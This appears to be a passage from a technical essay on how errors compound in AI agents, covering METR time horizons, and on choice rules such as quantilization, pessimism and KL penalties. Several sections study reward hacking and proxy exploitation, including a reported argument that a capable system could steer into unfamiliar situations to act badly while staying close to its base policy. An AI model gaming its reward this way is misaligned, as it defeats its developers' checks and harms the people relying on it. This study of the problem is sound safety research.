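Errors also build up inside a plan before the system acts. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the total error. Suppose a plan lasts H steps and the true reward at each step is between 0 and R points. The value model is off by at most d points on each reward, and each one-step forecast misplaces at most a share t of the probability. The real and predicted processes start in the same state and follow the same policy.

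1. Pair the real and predicted processes so that they agree as often as the probabilities allow. At each step they then separate with probability at most t.
2. Payoff number k comes after k − 1 steps, so by then they have separated with probability at most (k − 1) × t.
3. Once they separate, the true payoffs of the two states can differ by up to R. The value model adds an error of at most d. The average error in payoff k is therefore at most d + (k − 1) × t × R.
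4. Adding up all H payoffs gives

error ≤ H × d + ½ × H × (H − 1) × t × R

The value model's errors grow in proportion to the length of the plan, but the forecasting errors can grow with the square of the length, because an early error affects every later payoff. If R is 1 and t is 0.01, the forecasting term is 0.45 points out of 10 for a plan of 10 steps, and 49.5 points out of 100 for a plan of 100 steps. By the basic guarantee, the regret from choosing among plans can be twice as large, so the bound at 100 steps is a loss of 99 of the 100 points.

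Real losses can come fairly close to the bound. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for every step it spends upright. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again, but its predictive model leaves out falls. The model predicts 100 points over 100 steps, but the robot earns 63 on average. If a fallen robot instead has a 10% chance of getting up at each step, it earns about 92 points on average, even though the model is just as wrong about falls. However long the task lasts, the robot then spends no more than about 9% of its time on the floor, so the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

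### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found the same quadratic growth in programs that learn by imitating an expert. Recordings of a skilled driver, for example, contain few examples of a car halfway off the road. If a program trained on those recordings steers wrongly once, it may reach a situation its training didn't cover and then make a mistake at every remaining step.

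Let ε be the program's error rate in situations the expert would encounter. A first mistake at step k has a probability of at most ε and can lead to at most H − k + 1 mistakes, counting itself. Adding up over all steps gives a limit on the average number of mistakes:

ε × H × (H + 1) / 2

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the program could make up to 50.5 mistakes on average. If mistakes had no after-effects, the average would be 1. A developer who tests the program only on the expert's recordings would measure the same 1% error rate in both cases.

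Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon described a remedy in 2011. The program drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these cases to the training data, retrains the program and repeats the process. The program thus learns how to act after its own mistakes. Apart from the loss due to learning, its extra loss is at most u × H × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

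If the expert can steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to H. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the loss again grows with the square of H.

### Language models that repeat their own errors

Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models, using a task simple enough to rule out poor planning or missing knowledge as the cause of failures. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%.

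Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, very large models stayed nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length itself caused some of their decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models that answered without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is more mistakes.

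Self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely, cannot reduce the number of steps a model completes before its first error, because there are no past errors until then. It matters when a task can still succeed after some mistakes. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it has the same 63% chance of making at least one mistake as a model whose error rate stays at 1%, but it makes 4.3 mistakes on average instead of 1, and someone has to find and repair the extra ones.

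Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models without such training, but asking them to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem. Self-conditioning is therefore a weakness of particular models and set-ups, and developers can avoid it.

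Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most additions each model could perform with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940, so both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps.

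These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, but they caution that success at adding numbers is necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks. In practical work, steps vary in difficulty and more than one plan may be correct.

### Measuring the length of real tasks

METR, a research organization, tests AI agents on software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. These horizons refer to human working time, not how long the agent can run.

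METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the tasks AI models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time. Both lengths, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had doubled about every seven months.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple explanation for the difference. An agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. This is the step-success formula with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

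The hypothesis fixes the ratio between any two horizons. For 80% and 50%, it is

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length almost four years after the 50% horizon does. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the delay would be about a year and a half.

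Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the 0.322 his curve predicts, given the noise. He found that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the same curve to a set of mathematical programming problems. The half-lives of 22 models ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4. Each fit used only six groups of problems, so these results are a weak test of the curve's exact shape.

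The hypothesis of a constant failure rate fitted humans badly. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% instead of 0.4% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

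### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.09, less than a third of what a constant failure rate predicts.

By February 2026 Ord had abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

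S(t) = e^−(t/λ)^k

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, while the estimate for humans was 0.37.

The choice of curve matters most to a principal who needs high reliability. The table shows the other horizons that different curves imply when the 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's curve, the log-logistic, gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines.

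| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 72 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Log-logistic, matched to 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull, matched to 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 2 seconds |

On all five curves, the agent completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time differs between the curves by a factor of about 100. Ord concluded that these 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and METR chose not to estimate horizons at very high success rates in its first study because it had too little data. A principal therefore learns almost nothing from a headline figure of nearly five hours about which tasks could be handed over without checking the result.

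In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and said it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. If the failure rate were constant, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

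### Why the 80% horizon may be so short

Part of the gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end of that range, 27 minutes would be 0.25 of the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR (2026) increased that number to 31 and expanded the whole suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which narrowed the intervals. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also suspected noise, because the two horizons had previously grown together. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, which would have explained its ratio, but the estimate was similar to those for other models, and he wrote that he was puzzled.

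A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce the gap. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task. But the short tasks it fails are mostly hard, and the long tasks it completes are nearly all easy, so the failure rate across the whole suite seems to fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

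Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. A log-logistic curve has a β of 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. So the evidence that changed Ord's mind does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

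The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. A small change in ability or a little noise can therefore move a horizon a long way within that range, and the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is near the top of it. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the tasks.

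Success may decline with task length for some reason other than compounding errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, another forum post, treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, much as chess ratings describe the strength of players. In the simplest version of this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than a constant error rate does. If this explanation is right, a 16-hour task is hard because it needs more skill, and dividing it into short pieces might not help. If compounding errors are the cause, checking the work after each piece should help a great deal.

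### What repeated attempts show

Repeated attempts at the same task can provide information that the success curve lacks. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant at z, it completes a length t with probability e^(−zt). Two independent attempts both succeed with probability

(e^(−zt))² = e^(−z × 2t)

If an AI system's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. Zhao showed that this rule still holds when results are averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. Under this rule, the task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary 50% horizon, which is the length at which one attempt succeeds half the time. It should be shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of less than 2 if the failure rate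 rises within tasks, and by a factor of more than 2 if the rate falls.

The evidence suggests that the rate does not fall. A constant rate would give a factor of 4 for four attempts, but Zhao cites a study that found average factors of only 2.33 and 2.39 in two releases of METR's data. In his own analysis of pairs of attempts, no model had a factor clearly above 2. In the older release, all five leading models had factors clearly below 2, even when he compared only attempts from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault.

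The case for a rising rate is weaker. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in this way had factors clearly below 2. When he used all pairs of attempts but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had a factor clearly below 2. Anything that makes separate attempts succeed or fail together would also lower the factor. Even a real result could mean that tasks get harder for the agent faster than human time increases, with no change in the agent's reliability during a task. Zhao proposes testing agents several times on shortened versions of the same task, which would separate these explanations.

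Attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and attempts were independent, one AI system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours is therefore better described as reliable on some five-hour tasks and almost always failing on others than as having an even chance on each. A principal would gain much more from being able to tell the two groups apart than from letting the agent try again.

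### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A systematic error recurs in the same direction each time, while an inconsistent error varies from one attempt to the next. The average squared error of an estimate is the sum of the two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a system underestimates a journey by 6 minutes on average, which is its bias, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. Its average squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. Averaging 16 independent estimates reduces the variance from 64 to 4 and the average squared error to 40. Averaging more estimates can't bring the error below 36, because the bias stays the same.

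Random errors also build up more slowly than consistent ones. If a robot overestimates or underestimates each step by 1 centimetre at random, it will typically be about 10 centimetres off after 100 steps, because most of the errors cancel. If it always overestimates by 1 centimetre, it will be 100 centimetres off. After 10,000 steps, the random errors will typically add up to about 1 metre and the consistent ones to 100 metres. A bias too small to notice in any single decision can therefore cause most of the total error over a long series.

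*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 study by Hägele and colleagues, divides the failures of AI models into bias and variance, and calls the share due to variance "incoherence". This share rose the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones in some tests and more incoherent in others. Bias can also grow while the share due to variance rises. The finding is consistent with the unanimous results in METR's data, because an agent can fail a task every time and make a different mistake on each attempt.

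### Repair and irreversible steps

An agent that finds and repairs its mistakes can complete far longer tasks than the step-success formula suggests. If it repairs a mistake with probability c before the mistake does harm, its effective failure rate per step is

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, and a fraction c = 0.9 of its mistakes are repaired. The repairs cut the rate of unrepaired mistakes from 1% to 0.1% per step, which has the same effect as making a tenth as many mistakes. The 50% horizon, the number of steps the system can take with an even chance of leaving no mistake unrepaired, grows from 69 to 693.

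In METR's first study, the researchers read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The newer models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. An agent can learn from a failed software test that something is wrong, but if it only rereads its own argument, it may accept the same false step again. So c can be close to zero for systematic errors even if it is high for careless ones.

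Some steps can't be undone. A system can rewrite a draft, but it can't recall a payment that the recipient has spent or restore data after deleting the only copy. Suppose one step in ten is irreversible and the agent repairs every mistake on the others. With p = 0.99, its failure rate is then 0.1% per step, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps. In general, if a share v of the steps is irreversible, even perfect repair of the others can lengthen the horizon by a factor of at most about 1/v.

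Checks before irreversible steps are therefore especially valuable. In a task of 100 steps, an agent with p = 0.99 and no ability to repair mistakes succeeds 37% of the time. If it can repair all mistakes except those on ten irreversible steps, it succeeds 90% of the time. Adding a check before each of those ten steps that catches nine in ten mistakes raises the success rate to 99%. This assumes that everyone knows which steps are irreversible. If an agent's predictive model wrongly classifies a deletion as reversible, the agent will skip the check before that deletion.

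## Choice rules that allow for error in the evaluation

Checks catch some mistakes before they do harm. A designer can guard against the rest by changing how the system uses its estimates to choose, so that it does not always take the action with the highest score.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to speed up its website. Leaving the site alone is worth zero points. Each action's error range is the range that should contain its true value, and its base frequency is how often the company's engineers choose it when they face this problem.

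| Action | Estimate | Error range | Base frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the servers | 40 | 35 to 45 | 50% |
| Add a server | 55 | 50 to 60 | 30% |
| Rewrite a slow database query | 70 | 60 to 80 | 15% |
| Move to a new database | 80 | 50 to 110 | 4% |
| Delete old customer records | 90 | −500 to 100 | 1% |

Deleting the records has the highest estimated value, but another department may still need them. The next table shows what the system would do under several rules, and how much value each rule gives up on average if every estimate is right. The last column gives the average true value under each rule if the deletion is actually worth −500 points and the other estimates are right.

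| Rule | Choice | Cost if estimates are right | Value if deletion is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest estimate | Delete | 0 | −500 |
| Satisficing: any action estimated at 50 or more, at random | Add, rewrite, move or delete, 25% each | 16.3 | −73.8 |
| Quantilization: sample from the top 20% of the engineers' choices | Rewrite 75%, move 20%, delete 5% | 17 | 43.5 |
| Pessimism: take the highest lower limit | Rewrite | 20 | 70 |
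| KL penalty of 10 points per nat | Restart 6%, add 16%, rewrite 35%, move 26%, delete 17% | 18.1 | −30.8 |
| Copy the engineers | Base frequencies | 38.9 | 45.2 |

Pessimism does best here in a disaster, but only because someone supplied an error range wide enough to include it.

### Satisficing

A system that follows Simon's rule takes the first action it finds that scores above a threshold. This saves effort and often ends the search before the system reaches strange options, but it does not rule them out. If the threshold is 50, deleting the records and adding a server are both acceptable, and the system will delete the records if it considers that option first.

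One way to make the rule more definite is to choose the action most likely to produce an outcome that meets the threshold. A system that needs only 20 paperclips would then choose a certain 20 over a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. But a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, points out that such a system is still a maximizer. Its value model gives 1 to every outcome that meets the threshold and 0 to the rest. If it were told to make a website fast enough, it might buy hundreds of servers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Armstrong's own objection was that a satisficer could meet its goal by building a maximizer, since the rule doesn't penalize doing so.

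*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a later forum post, describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. They gain nothing by overshooting, but the target alone doesn't exclude extreme actions. A system aiming for an average of 65 points could rewrite the query two-thirds of the time and add a server otherwise, but it could also toss a coin to choose between restarting the servers and deleting the records.

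### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that makes extreme actions unlikely without identifying them. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated value and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, presents the rule as a formal version of satisficing. If engineers choose an action estimated at 50 or more half the time, a satisficer that samples from their usual choices until it finds such an action is a quantilizer with q = 0.5.

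The guarantee concerns harm that the value model leaves out. Let B(a) be the base frequency of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes a, and c(a) ≥ 0 the unmodelled harm that a does.

1. Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q, because the quantilizer discards some actions and divides the frequencies of the rest by q.
2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a).
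3. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm of the base distribution.

The guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. A quantilizer also gets the highest average estimate of any rule with this guarantee. If all the harm might come from a single unknown action, a safe rule can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer maximizes the average estimate within that limit by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring actions as far as allowed.

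Choosing q is harder. In the disaster case, the estimate for the deletion is 590 points too high, and the engineers choose it 1% of the time, so the base harm is 5.9 points.

| q | Average estimate | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 11.8 | 50.4 |
| 0.2 | 73.0 | 29.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.05 | 82.0 | 118.0 | −36.0 |

Of these settings, q = 0.5 is the best. At q = 0.2, the company would do slightly worse than if it copied its engineers. Goldilocks' Law also favours moderate optimization, but the right amount here depends on the base harm, which the company doesn't know. Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty, asking how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

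### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. If the engineers caused a serious data loss one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause one every time. MIRI also warns of cases where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. In such cases, the base distribution may be acceptable because its benefits outweigh its harms, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

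A very safe base has the opposite problem. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an AI system that took random actions while maintaining a power grid's software would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because even getting a change accepted requires skill. But if only one random action in a billion is useful, q must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to reliably take a useful action, which raises the limit on harm to a billion times the base harm.

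Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a company has ten backup copies of its data and needs only one. Its engineers delete each copy with an independent probability of 10%, so they lose all ten about once in 10 billion cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 can raise each probability to 50%, and all ten copies are then lost about once in 1,000 cases. The risk is almost 10 million times higher because the factor of 5 applies to each of the ten decisions. To keep the overall factor at 5, the system would have to quantilize whole plans or use a q of about 0.85 for each decision, which leaves it little room to improve on the engineers.

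If the harms of separate decisions add up, the original limit carries over to the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, assumes that harms are independent in order to extend quantilization to multi-step problems, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The backup example violates that assumption, because deleting one copy does harm only if the others are gone.

The proof assumes that the value model misses harms, but it may also miss benefits. For example, the engineers might restart servers partly to install security updates, which the value model doesn't count. A quantilizer that stops restarting them loses that benefit. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proved that if the missing benefits have no upper limit but the missing harms do, either copying the base or maximizing the estimate has a better guarantee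 than any quantilizer between them.

He then tested quantilizers on three modified video games and control tasks, using recordings of human play as the base. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but failed the real task, and quantilizers did better than these agents. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A quantilizer also has fewer recordings to learn from than an imitator, since the top tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38.

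### Choosing by a lower limit

A pessimistic rule picks the action whose error range has the highest lower limit. Let L(a) be the lower limit for action a, b the action the system picks, and a* the best action.

1. U(b) ≥ L(b), because the limit is valid.
2. L(b) ≥ L(a*), because the system picked the highest limit.
3. Therefore U(a*) − U(b) ≤ U(a*) − L(a*).

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) gives this argument for systems that learn from existing data. The regret is at most the amount by which the lower limit understates the best action's value. A poorly understood action does no harm as long as its lower limit is low enough, whereas under the basic guarantee one badly overrated action anywhere in the list could lead to a bad choice.

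Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain that underestimates do less damage than overestimates because a system that underrates one good action can still pick another that it rates correctly. They expect harmful overestimates to be common, because most real tasks have a huge number of policies, few of them good, and too little data to evaluate most of them.

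In the raffle with 56 widgets, the winner picked a widget about half the time. If she subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate (2 points for the book and 8 for a widget), she picks a widget in fewer than 1% of raffles. Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, this method needs no prior, but she must know how noisy her estimates are. The margin must also grow with the number of options. With normal noise, a limit two standard deviations below the estimate is still above the true value for about 23 options in every 1,000. For a 97.5% chance that all 1,000 limits are below the true values, the margin has to be about 4.1 standard deviations.

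Pessimism has been especially useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn a policy from fixed records without experimenting. For example, a program might learn from hospital records because experimenting on patients would be dangerous. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyzed a method that works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the value of each action. Programs that can experiment often add the same quantity as a bonus, so that they try unfamiliar actions more often.

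Earlier theory usually required the records to cover all relevant actions well. Jin and colleagues proved that with a valid penalty, the loss depends only on how well the records cover what the best policy would do. In a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. No method can remove the remaining loss, because a system can't learn the best policy from records that contain no information about it.

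Buckman and colleagues describe a case in which pessimism and imitation lead to different behaviour. If a dataset contains a few expert recordings and many random ones, an imitator learns mostly from the random behaviour, while a pessimistic system can still act much like the expert.

### The worst case over a set of models

Separate error ranges for each action don't show how the errors are related. A system can instead keep a set of models that might be true and choose the action with the best worst case:

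choose a to maximize min over m in C of U_m(a)

Here C is the set of models and U_m(a) is the expected value of a if model m is true.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter used this rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent adds models to the set, starting with the most probable given the evidence, until their total probability passes a chosen level. A higher level includes less probable models and makes the agent more cautious. The agent can also let a mentor act in its place. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. In the long run, it also performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. These results assume that the true model is among those the agent started with and that the mentor's actions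 are safe.

It is hard to guarantee that a system's set of models contains the truth, because the world is far more complicated than the system. Demski and Garrabrant note that ordinary Bayesian learning has little guarantee of good choices when the true model is missing. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to address this problem. In their theory, a hypothesis need not describe the world completely. It can be a set of probability distributions that agree on some facts and leave others open. A hypothesis about the website might specify how each repair affects its speed but leave open who uses the old records. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case across the possibilities left open.

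The records show why a single prior can be unsatisfactory. Let p be the probability that another department needs them. The deletion is then worth

90 × (1 − p) − 500 × p = 90 − 590p

The deletion beats rewriting the query, which scores 70 points, if p is below 3.4%. A Bayesian system must choose one value of p, even if nobody can defend 2% over 5%, so its decision depends on an arbitrary number. If the system instead considers every p from 0 to 20% and judges each option by its worst case, the deletion scores −28 points and the system rewrites the query.

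Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent abandon its plan halfway, because new information may change which possibility is worst. The infra-Bayesian update rule avoids this by keeping track of how well the plan would have done if the information had been different. Roughly, the theory guarantees that if the real world fits one of the agent's partial hypotheses, and the agent can learn that hypothesis without irreversible mistakes, the agent will eventually do about as well as the hypothesis allows in the worst case. The agent doesn't need a complete and correct model, but someone must still make the partial hypotheses broad enough to include the truth. The theory is largely mathematical, and there is little experimental evidence so far about how well practical systems could use it.

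### The objection that pessimism prevents action

For nearly any action, someone can imagine a model in which it ends in disaster. If the set includes all of these models, nearly every action has a terrible worst case, and the system may do nothing. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes inaction as one extreme of a trade-off, where the system is safe but has no practical use. At the other extreme, a system that only maximizes expected value runs a significant risk of a bad outcome.

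Part of the answer is that doing nothing has a worst case too. Suppose a sale may bring heavy traffic to the website, which would reduce the value of every option by 200 points. The lower limit for rewriting the query would fall to −140, but the value of leaving the site alone would fall from zero to −200, so rewriting the query would still be at least 60 points better. The −140 looks unacceptable only when compared with the value of leaving the site alone without the extra traffic. Comparing options within each model removes uncertainty that affects them equally. It doesn't help when only acting carries the risk, as with giving a new drug to a stable patient.

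The designer can also exclude implausible models. Buckman and colleagues include a setting that ranges from no pessimism to full pessimism, and find that an intermediate value is generally best. But the system will ignore any danger that only the excluded models predict, so the designer must judge how unlikely a disaster has to be before the system can ignore it.

A cautious system may never gather the evidence that would justify being less cautious. If a company's system never deletes records, for example, the company will not learn whether deletion is safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent can get such evidence by learning from what its mentor does, so it can become less cautious, but only about actions the mentor is willing to try.

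### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers of language models rarely compute error ranges for every answer. They usually rely on the KL penalty instead:

maximize (average of r′ under π) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r′ is the reward model's score, π the new policy, π₀ the base policy and λ the price of each nat of divergence. The solution is

π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × e^(r′(a)/λ)

Buckman and colleagues show that staying close to past behaviour is a crude form of pessimism, in which the system treats every departure as uncertain, however much data supports it. A system with a fixed penalty for departures may therefore never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

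The KL penalty also controls rare actions poorly. In the website example, the KL rule and the quantilizer have almost the same average estimate, at 71.9 and 73 points. The KL rule stays closer to the engineers' habits, with a divergence of 1.05 nats compared with the quantilizer's 1.61, but it deletes the records 17% of the time, while the quantilizer deletes them 5% of the time. The same weakness allows catastrophic Goodhart when scores have heavy tails.

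Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different measure, the chi-squared divergence. For a choice among separate actions it is

χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1

Squaring the probabilities makes large increases in rare actions expensive. By this measure the KL rule is further from the engineers than the quantilizer, at 4.6 against 4. The measure also leads to a useful guarantee. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of r > 0 under the base policy, and G is the proxy's average gain in standard deviations, the gain in true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

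(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed and r is 0.9. Sampling from the top 10% raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and gives a χ² of 9, so true value must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. For the top 1%, χ² is 99 and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. In experiments in four realistic settings, including language model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a χ² penalty on the situations a policy reaches prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on its actions.

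Other recent results suggest that the KL penalty has limited power. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues compared Best-of-N with an idealized version of KL-penalized training, which reweights 8,192 sampled answers by the formula above. The best achievable gold score depended on the amount of training data in nearly the same way under both methods, so the penalty did not remove the limit set by the data. Huang and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis showed how Best-of-N's performance can decline, proposed a replacement based on the chi-squared measure. They proved that, with a suitable penalty setting, its performance does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

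The quality of the base policy also limits how well a penalty for diverging from it works. In a language model, the base policy is a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in 2024 that a good predictor assigns some probability to strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because a person might behave that way. A capable system could then steer into such situations and act badly while diverging little from the base policy. They noted that systems at the time were too weak to show exactly this failure.

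### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately. The policy can optimize the lowest score in the group, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both are practical forms of pessimism that use disagreement as a proxy for the error range.

Coste and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles in a setting like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. With Best-of-N, the cautious scores nearly eliminated the decline in gold reward and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded less favourably that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models with separate pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn from large amounts of text, made a better ensemble than models that differed only in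 later training. Even then, all the members sometimes made the same mistake, and the policy exploited it.

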